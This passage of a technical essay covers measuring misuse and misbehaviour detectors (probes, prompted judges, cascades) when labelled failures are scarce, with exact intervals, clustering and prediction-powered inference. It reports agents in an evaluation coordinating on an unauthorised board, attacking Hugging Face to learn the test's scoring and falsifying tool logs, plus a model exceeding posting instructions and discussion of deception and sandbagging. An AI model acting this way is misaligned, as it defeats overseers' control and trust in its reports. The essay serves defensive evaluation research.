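| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
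| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than changing the pooling, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Changing the pooling also requires no long positive examples, which helps a team with few labelled failures. But it did little for the other shifts, and the selected probe still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of reworded ones.

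The weighted error hides this because a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues first counted it 50 times as much, but changed the weights when they saw how many attacks the classifiers missed. Under the original weights, the selected probe had a lower error than all three Gemini models. Whether a probe beats a language model therefore depends partly on how much weight a developer gives to false alarms.

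### A probe backed by a language model

A *cascade* decides the clear cases with a classifier that takes little compute and the rest with one that takes more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt that scores below the lower threshold as harmless and one that scores above the upper threshold as an attack. It passes anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

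The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Flash alone had an error of 2.04%, and a cascade that passed only some prompts to Flash had a lower error at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the cascade passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Passing more raised the error, because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong.

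These differences in error are much less certain than the savings. The 95% intervals of most settings overlap, and they leave out part of the uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. The probe's interval accounts for variation between those starting points but not for the limited number of test prompts, while Flash's interval accounts only for the limited number of test prompts. The cascade is probably about as accurate as Flash, at a small fraction of the cost.

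A team with eight labelled failures could choose thresholds that send 8% of its ordinary transcripts to a language model, using only those transcripts. But it would need failures to estimate what share of them the probe discards as harmless. Even if all eight scored above the lower threshold, the probe could be discarding up to 31% of failures, at 95% confidence.

### Judges that need no training labels

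A *prompted judge* is a language model that reads a transcript together with written instructions and returns a verdict. Flash is the prompted judge in the cascade. A team can have one running in an afternoon without labelled failures, but the team can't tell how good the judge is without them.

The three Gemini models in the table had the same instructions, but Flash Lite missed over half of the long attacks and Flash missed 6%. Pro, the most expensive, missed more attacks than Flash in all five attack sets and raised fewer false alarms in all four harmless sets, so it applied a stricter standard for what counted as an attack. Finding these differences required labelled examples. Eight failures would usually be enough to distinguish Flash from Flash Lite on long attacks, but not Flash from Pro.

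Kramár and colleagues also wrote eight alternative prompts. Some caught more attacks and some raised fewer false alarms, but none beat the original on both. Changing the wording had much the same effect as moving a threshold, and a team needs labels to choose either the wording or the threshold.

### Where Anthropic's labels came from

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a written constitution that lists permitted and restricted content. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an early study of adding probes, used about 70,000 training prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Claude models wrote all the prompts from the constitution, and a program then translated, disguised or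 reformatted many of them. Each prompt's label therefore comes from what Claude was told to write.

They tested the probes on about 4,000 harmful prompts made in a similar way, some disguised in unfamiliar ways, and on 2,500 prompts from people paid to attack an earlier system. Their best probes did about as well as a separate classifier that takes 2% as much compute to run as the main model. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier they tried, but taking the peak of a moving average fixed this. Two companies therefore found the same weakness and a similar remedy. But the attackers had been working against other classifiers, and nobody had yet tried to defeat the probes.

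Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, extended the probes to the model's replies. They used the same kind of synthetic data, but labelled each exchange with a probability of harm from a classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The original yes-or-no labels worked about as well. A quarter of the data was enough, and more didn't help. That is still far more than a handful of examples, and Wu and Wei found that the same probe design performed close to chance on some tasks with 32 labels.

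Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as the model writes it. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that beginning as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the training loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ is 1. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. The same method would let a safety team label whole transcripts without marking the sentence where the failure happens.

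In the finished system, a probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. This works better than pairing two classifiers because a probe and a classifier share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do.

### Figures from real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. In their own comparison on production traffic, the previous generation flagged 0.073% and two intermediate designs flagged under 0.04%. They also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% of extra refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured on 5,000 conversations, which makes the improvement look larger. The clearer improvement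 is in extra computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1%, down from 23.7%.

A flag rate is good evidence that a detector is tolerable in use, and no laboratory test can provide that evidence. But readers can infer little from it about how many attacks the detector catches. The system would flag 5,000 out of ten million exchanges, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were real attacks or how many attacks the system missed.

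Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system and found one serious weakness. The previous system had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 on average, so finding only one is no real evidence that the new system is harder to defeat.

Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because neither company has released its attack data. Anthropic also gives only illustrative costs for its 2025 probes. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs with Gemma-2-9B on public datasets, where the training and test data were alike. The new pooling method had no clear advantage over an ordinary attention probe in those tests, which fits their explanation that it helps with long prompts.

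Both companies were also looking for misuse, where the evidence is in the text and an expert or a language model can supply thousands of positive examples. These results show that probes can be useful at production scale and use little compute, but they are weak evidence about whether probes would work on a model that hides its own aims.

### A thousand transcripts from one incident

The Hugging Face attack is closer to what a safety team fears. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's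 scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and an internal research model was the main driver.

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, so OpenAI now has hundreds of confirmed positives for at least one kind of failure. But they all come from one incident in which agents copied one another, so they amount to far fewer independent cases. OpenAI also found most of the transcripts by searching for text that identified the board. A probe trained on them could therefore learn to detect references to the board instead of the failure, unless its negatives came from the same experiments, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

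The transcripts are also difficult to label. Many are millions of tokens long. The investigators spent around $400,000 on computation in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, though that total also covered analysis of the board. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

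In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool records, apparently as small experiments. If an agent can alter its tool log, a false report may match the log, and an evaluation that compares the two, as AgentDecept does, will then label the failure as ordinary behaviour.

An alarm leads to a confirmed failure only after someone investigates it. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged related activity on June 27 and that the run was allowed to continue. Outside organisations have also reported incidents. On August 3, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a test.

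### Turning incidents into tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had missed. For instance, it was told to post its results only to OpenAI's internal Slack, but it also published them on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, and added a monitor that reads a whole run instead of judging each action separately.

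OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI also reports that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use.

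OpenAI gives no counts or rates for any of this in the post, and doesn't say whether it kept the replayed cases separate from those it used to design the monitor. If they overlap, the replay shows that the monitor handles known failures, but not that it would catch a new one. OpenAI published the post on July 20, just over a week after the attack on Hugging Face began. That attack happened during evaluations, not the internal use described in the post, so safeguards built from incidents in one setting may not help in another.

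OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists evaluation and alignment auditing among the company's responses to the attack. ExploitGym's designers estimated that between 30% and 40% of its tasks were impossible by the permitted route, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began to look for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. These findings suggest a test that would be easy to build, in which a team gives its agents many kinds of impossible task and checks whether they report the problem or try to get round it.

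Replays also need a control. OpenAI notes that a replayed model may not repeat its original misbehaviour, because its outputs are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If a model repeats a given failure in 30% of replays, five replays will all be clean 17% of the time even with no new safeguards. To tell an improvement from luck, the team would have to replay each case many times with both the old and new safeguards.

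## Testing a detector when confirmed failures are few or disputed

Suppose the team with eight confirmed failures trains a probe on manufactured examples, tests it on all eight real ones, and finds that it catches every one. Its measured recall is 100%, but a probe that catches only 70% of failures would still catch eight in a row about 6% of the time. How low the true recall could be depends on whether the eight are separate cases and whether they are really failures.

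### Exact intervals for recall

An *exact binomial interval*, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives the range of true recalls that are compatible with a result. Its lower limit is the recall at which a result this good or better would happen 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the recall at which a result this bad or worse would happen 2.5% of the time. If the detector catches all eight failures, the lower limit $p$ solves

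$$p^8 = 0.025$$

which gives 0.63. The upper limit is 100%, since a perfect detector would also catch all eight. A team that only wants a lower limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which raises the limit to 69%.

| Failures tested | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 63% to 100% |
| 8 | 7 | 47% to 99.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 16% to 84% |
| 20 | 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 72 | 72 | 95% to 100% |

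Many evaluation reports use a normal approximation instead, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With eight out of eight, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) didn't fix this. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation available in standard software, or a Bayesian interval that starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. They consider exact intervals wider than necessary.

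Their main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, as that method assumes. They also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. An exact interval covers the true recall at least 95% of the time whatever that recall is, so it suits a safety claim even though it is wider. When a detector catches eight out of eight failures, the choice between Wilson's method and the Bayesian one matters little, since their lower limits are 68% and 66%.

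Eight failures are also too few to choose between most detectors. If one detector catches all eight and another catches five, they differ on three failures. When two equally good detectors differ on three failures, one of them will catch all three a quarter of the time. To pass a sign test at the 5% level, one detector would have to catch at least six failures that the other misses, and miss none that the other catches.

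### False positives and base rates

The false positive rate is much easier to measure because it requires only ordinary transcripts. If the team sets its threshold on 5,000 of them and the detector flags 50 of another 5,000, the exact interval for the rate is 0.7% to 1.3%. The team should read the 50 before counting them as false alarms, since one could be a failure that nobody had noticed.

When failures are rare, the false positive rate largely determines how much work a detector creates. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the base rate, the share of alarms that are real is

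$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If one transcript in 100,000 contains a failure, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 0.8 failures per 100,000 transcripts on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That is about 1,250 false alarms for every failure caught. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 104 hours to find one failure.

Uncertainty about recall hardly changes this, since any recall from 63% to 100% gives between 1,000 and 1,600 false alarms per failure caught. For one alarm in ten to be real, the team would need a false positive rate of about 0.007%. At that rate, its 10,000 ordinary transcripts would produce less than one false alarm on average. A million would produce about 72, enough to measure the rate to within about a quarter of its value. A developer can solve this problem because ordinary transcripts are easy to get.

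### Many transcripts from one incident

The binomial interval assumes that the failures are independent. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were not, so a detector that catches one of them will probably catch many. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two transcripts from the same incident, in whether the detector catches them, then $m$ transcripts are worth roughly

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

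independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 700 transcripts are worth about ten, and 7,000 would still be worth about ten.

Now consider 300 transcripts from three incidents, 100 from each. The detector catches every transcript from two of the incidents and none from the third, so its recall is 67%. Treating the transcripts as independent gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues discuss a *clustered standard error* that corrects for this. For recall it can be written as

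$$\text{SE}_{\text{clust}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{t}\left(c_t - n_t\,\hat r\right)^2}$$

where incident $t$ has $n_t$ transcripts, of which the detector catches $c_t$, $\hat r$ is the overall recall and $N$ the total number of transcripts. The sum is large when the detector catches nearly everything from some incidents and very little from others. In this example the standard error rises to 27 points, the same as for three independent cases.

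*evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered intervals from the table of results that an evaluation already produces. But the clustering correction needs many incidents. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered intervals were also too narrow when data were scarce, and the only method with the right coverage was a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate. With a single incident, the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero, because that incident's recall is also the overall recall. In the worst case, where the detector catches either all of an incident's transcripts or none of them, one incident counts as one case. The exact 95% interval for one caught out of one is 2.5% to 100%.

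All transcripts from one incident therefore have to go on the same side of the split between training and test data. If the team divided the 700 transcripts at random, the probe could learn to recognise the message board, which would also appear in the test data. The team should train on all incidents but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each incident. It should also keep together several runs of one staged task, or several conversations with one attacker. If the team's eight failures come from only five separate incidents and the detector catches them all, treating each incident as one case reduces the lower limit on recall from 63% to 48%.

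Recall per transcript may also be the wrong target. A detector that flagged only one in twenty of the agents that joined the attack would still have raised about 35 alarms, and investigating one could have been enough to uncover the other participants. When a lone agent forges a return label, the detector has only one transcript to catch. The team should report both the share of transcripts caught and the share of incidents that raised at least one alarm.

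### Whether to train or test on a failure

If the team trains on four failures and tests on the other four, both the detector and the test are weaker. With 4,096 independent activations and a true separation of 4, the mean-difference formula gives an AUROC of 0.64 for four training failures and 0.69 for eight. Even if the detector catches all four test failures, the confidence interval for recall extends down to 40%.

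Tyagi and Heimersheim used no positives to choose settings, but they still needed a separate test set that was half positives, which a team with eight failures doesn't have. They suggest that experts could choose settings by hand after studying the few failures and how the probe behaves on them. That would help the team build the probe, but the team could no longer use those failures as a clean test of it.

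Reusing the failures to choose settings can greatly inflate the score. If the team tries 20 combinations of layer and penalty that would each catch half of all new failures, and their results are independent, the best will catch 6.5 of the eight failures on average, for an apparent recall of 82%. Real combinations make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but the team can't measure it without more failures.

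Leave-one-out testing avoids most of the dilemma. Each failure gets its score from a probe trained on the other seven, and any settings for that probe must be chosen using only those seven. The team can then train the final probe on all eight. The eight probes used for scoring share most of their training data, so the exact interval is only approximate here.

If the detector doesn't learn from the real failures, as with a prompted judge or a probe trained only on manufactured failures, the team can use all eight for testing. The team can use new failures for both testing and training if it scores each one with the current detector before adding it to the training data. After a year or two, those first scores would make up a test that nobody had tuned against.

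### A few expert labels and many automatic ones

Confirming a failure takes an expert a long time, while a language model can judge every transcript cheaply but with errors. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines the two to estimate an average, such as the share of runs in which an agent deceives its user. Experts label a random sample of $m$ runs, which the judge labels too, and the judge alone labels $n$ others. In the form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses, the estimate is

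$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(Y_j - \lambda\hat Y_j\big)$$

where $\hat Y$ is the judge's label, $Y$ the expert's, and $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts. If $\lambda$ is 0, this is the average of the expert labels. If $\lambda$ is 1, it is the judge's rate minus the judge's average error. For any $\lambda$ fixed in advance the estimate is right on average, even if the judge is biased.

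For example, a judge flags 24% of 10,000 runs. Experts label 200 other runs and find that the judge flagged 12 honest ones and missed 4 deceptive ones. Its average error is (12 − 4)/200, or 4 percentage points, so with $\lambda$ at 1 the estimate is 20%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance, which can be written as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{e-(p-\theta)^2}{m}$$

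where $p$ is the judge's rate, $\theta$ the true rate and $e$ the share of runs on which judge and expert disagree. Here $e$ is 16/200, and the standard error comes to 2.0 points. The 200 expert labels alone would give 2.8, so the judge's labels are worth about 190 more expert labels.

The same method does badly when failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is a failure, and the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary runs. With 2,000 expert labels and 10,000 judged runs, the expert labels alone give a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, while PPI with $\lambda$ at 1 gives 0.25. The judge makes ten times as many errors as there are failures, so correcting for those errors adds more noise than the judge removes. The best value of $\lambda$ is about 0.06, which reduces the variance by only 5% compared with using the expert labels alone.

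Finding that value takes labels too. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that PPI++, a version that estimates $\lambda$ from the data, can do worse than expert labels alone when there are few of them. The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), reports a similar failure in a test that measured deforestation with a deliberately crude predictor, where PPI needed 40 labels to reach a conclusion that took 35 without it. The team also can't use the expert-labelled runs to improve the judge's instructions because, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), intervals are too narrow when the same data influence both the predictions and the estimate.

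### Labelling by score

*Stratified labelling* uses automatic scores to decide which transcripts the experts read. The team sorts transcripts into bands by score, has experts label a random sample from each band, and weights each band's average by its size:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar y_h$$

where $N_h$ is the number of transcripts in band $h$, $N$ the total and $\bar y_h$ the share of failures among those labelled. As *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out, a poor classifier makes this estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people make the final decision on every labelled item.

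The method can also measure recall, which requires estimating how many failures a detector misses. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), the task was to find paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of a random sample, cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

When failures are rarer, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lowest-scoring band. For example, a detector might flag the 1,000 highest-scoring of 100,000 transcripts. Experts label 200 transcripts from each of three bands and find 20 failures among the flagged 1,000, 2 in the next 9,000 and none in the remaining 90,000. That implies about 100 failures in the top band, 90 in the middle and none at the bottom, for an estimated recall of 53%. A random sample of 600 would have contained about one failure, far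 too few to estimate recall.

Finding no failures in 200 transcripts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. In a bottom band of 90,000 transcripts, that could mean over 1,300 missed failures and a recall of under 7%. If the experts read 3,000 transcripts from that band and still found no failures, the upper limit would fall to about 90 missed failures. Most of the labels should therefore go where failures seem least likely, whereas a team looking for new failures would label where they seem most likely.

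Favouring the cases a model is least sure about when choosing what to label can produce confidence intervals that miss the true rate too often. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of fraudulent payments in a set of 142,404, of which only 223 were fraudulent, using labels for 2.5% of the set. Three methods that favoured the payments with the most uncertain predictions produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true share 63%, 65% and 82% of the time. With random sampling, the figure was 92%, with or without prediction-powered inference (PPI). Wu and colleagues suspect that the low coverage was due partly to the rarity of fraud and partly to 39 fraudulent payments to which their model had given a fraud probability below 1%. A method that labelled none of those 39 would underestimate both the fraud rate and the error in its estimate.

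Simple designs do well when outcomes are more common. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using automatic scores on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. When they divided the data into ten score bands and allocated labels in proportion to band size, adding a PPI-style correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. They also tried using a first round of labels to decide how to allocate the rest. This often made estimates more accurate on the question-answering systems, but the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

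None of this solves the shortage of labels. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that very few methods for testing classifiers handle rare categories on a very small labelling budget. The active-learning and stratified methods it reviews either need hundreds or thousands of initial labels or assume a budget of thousands.

### Experts may not agree on what a failure is

Intervals and corrections treat the expert's label as correct. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have labels they can trust for *strategic deception*, where a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To apply that label, an expert has to identify the model's beliefs and goals. Observers can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because they can guess that it wants food or safety, but with a language model they are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals.

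Some deceptive behaviour may be habitual rather than planned. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to conceal something, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take an investigation.

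Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false answer is deceptive. In one prompt from MASK, the benchmark that also supplied Tyagi and Heimersheim's dishonest answers, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, but also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. Under MASK's rules, this is a lie. But if the model took the prompt as a request for fiction, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues told the model that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always dropped the character and identified itself as Gemini.

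A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it claimed to be Qwen. It kept to the claim under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when faced with strong evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, so they conclude that the first prompt had probably changed its belief. A researcher who compared the claim with what Gemini normally says about itself would therefore probably be wrong to label it a lie. The same doubt applies to any dataset built by asking a neutral question to establish what the model believes, then assuming that it still believes this under pressure.

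### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but incomplete. One is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a developer could question a model after each task and check its answers for them. This might also expose an agent that misled its user by leaving something out. But the researcher still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether something it says while playing a character counts as false.

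Researchers can also take labels from a model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, few people would dispute the label "deceptive". But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. A detector that only picks up words about deceiving would therefore get a perfect score on such a test.

Model organisms can also be hard to label, because it is often unclear what they believe. One technique is to train a model on documents that describe a world in which a false claim is true. This doesn't always make the model believe the claim, especially if the claim is implausible, so researchers still have to test whether it does.

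The fourth option is to study agents doing real tasks, where a tool call can contradict what the agent tells its user. When the paper appeared in November 2025, it suggested that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Incidents in 2026 have since provided many more cases of serious misbehaviour, but motives are still hard to determine because an action in a real task has more possible explanations than one in a staged task.

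A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, and Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. They object that nobody can check without some trustworthy examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would need such evidence before taking a costly step like pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

Later work mostly supports their diagnosis. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates strategic deception as only "weakly plausible" on the evidence so far, although the review covers more studies of it than of any other property. The review concludes that none of these studies adequately separates strategic reasoning from learned patterns of conversation.

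### Labelling actions and measuring lies

A team can avoid much of the dispute by labelling what an agent did rather than what it intended. Zhang and colleagues count a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task or its outcome, and they make no claim about intent. Their judge must cite evidence from the run and may abstain. An agent that fails a task but says so counts as honest. *DecepEval* (2026) records intent separately. Its judge first decides whether there was behavioural deception, then marks strategic deception as supported, not applicable or lacking sufficient evidence. *DecepEval* also labels ordinary errors and tool failures separately.

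*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) advises running the same task with different incentives and different amounts of oversight to determine the label for intent. If an agent forges a return label only when it has reason to think that nobody will open the file, the forgery is less likely to be a simple reflex.

For the team with eight failures, behavioural labels are probably enough. A forged return label misleads the user whatever the agent intended, and the tool log is enough to establish what happened. If experts dispute some of the eight, the team can report its results with and without those cases. For example, if a detector catches seven of the eight, including all three disputed cases, it has caught four of the five undisputed ones, and the confidence interval for its detection rate on those five is 28% to 99%.

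Cooney and colleagues offer the strongest answer for people who do want to know what a model believes. They targeted lying, defined as stating something the model itself believes to be false, and checked their model organisms' beliefs using both written reasoning and unfamiliar tasks. The organisms trained to do badly at maths were given new questions, such as a hedge-fund interview puzzle that hid a maths problem in words, and in 94% of cases they reasoned about underperforming. The hidden aim had therefore spread beyond the training questions. This is much better evidence of belief than a label that records only which prompt a model received, though it still makes the belief only probable.

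Cooney and colleagues also separate two uses of a lie detector that need different standards of proof. Under the "weak hope", the detector is one auditing tool among several, and it can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. Behavioural labels are good enough to test that. Under the "strong hope", a developer would use the detector to claim, for instance, that there is at least a 95% probability that a model has no hidden goal. They consider this well out of reach, and the objections about reflexes, role-play and altered beliefs apply most strongly to this use.

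Some evidence supports relying on generalisation. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors in that study were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. If more capable models represent their own honesty more clearly, detectors trained on simple lies may improve without better training data. But most of those detectors did much worse on lies that researchers had trained into a model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which tests transfer between lies told on instruction and lies told without it, found that a method can detect deception without being able to control it. A probe that transfers may therefore be detecting a by-product of deception that a different model would lack.

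A few agreed cases would be enough to show that a detector doesn't generalise. If a detector trained on simple lies missed all eight strategic lies it was tested on, its recall on such cases would be at most 37% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), and the team would know not to rely on it. If it caught all eight, its recall would be at least 63% (the lower limit), but only for the kind of strategic deception that people could already recognise without the detector.

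## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Claude Opus 5 did not deceive its user in any of its 472 scored AgentDecept runs. A team with a result like this has no failures to test a detector on, and it can't tell whether the model never fails or fails once in 1,000 runs.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves a 5% chance of this is

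$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, a one-sided version of the exact binomial interval. The 472 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.64%, and 3,000 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to one in 1,000. To lower the limit to one in a million, the team would need 3 million clean runs. If one of its 3,000 runs fails, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, or one in 630.

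The rule assumes that the scoring catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and use tasks like those in deployment. If the 3,000 runs are 100 repeats of each of 30 tasks, the model could still fail every time on 10% of deployment tasks.

### Searching for a failure

The team could also search for failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) separates exploring rare events, which shows what they look like, from estimating their probability.

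Automated auditing agents search for situations in which a model fails. In Anthropic's Petri, one model plays the users and simulates the tools of the model under test over many turns, and another model scores the transcripts. Bloom, also from Anthropic, takes a researcher's description of a behaviour and generates scenarios meant to elicit it. If such an agent gets a failure in 20 of 100 conversations, that doesn't mean the model fails 20% of the time in ordinary use, because the agent chose the situations. The 20 transcripts still show developers what to fix, and they can become positive examples for a probe.

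Even a crude search can find many rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used Grok-3 to rewrite 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Many rewrites changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia about once in 5,000 tries, but it gave a harmful answer to one rewrite of that question about 45% of the time.

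Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in use and miss common ones by covering the wrong kind of input. A search that finds nothing also can't put an upper bound on the failure rate as the rule of three does, because the searcher did not draw the inputs at random from real use.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the failure. This probability is more informative than a single answer without the failure, because two queries may both have produced a refusal even though one would fail once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a large deployment.

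They first turn each probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$, from −2.63 at one in a million to −2.22 at one in 10,000 and 0.37 at a half. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the largest of many random draws tends towards one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. In one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then

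$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. They expect the Gumbel pattern by analogy with how a model's training loss falls as training continues, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, one query in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000. These two points give $a$ = −5.68 and $b$ = −19.5. Every tenfold increase in queries then divides $-\log p$ by 1.5, so it falls from 13.8 at 100 queries to 9.2 at 1,000, 6.1 at 10,000 and 4.1 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore a failure probability of about 1.7%, although no query in the test exceeded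 one in 10,000.

If the line holds and the model answers each of the 100,000 queries once, the chance of at least one failure is roughly 10%. This is several times the risk from the worst query alone, because many less risky queries add to the total.

The forecast depends heavily on a few test queries. If the line had reached only one in 100,000 at the top of the test, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower.

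### How accurate the forecasts were

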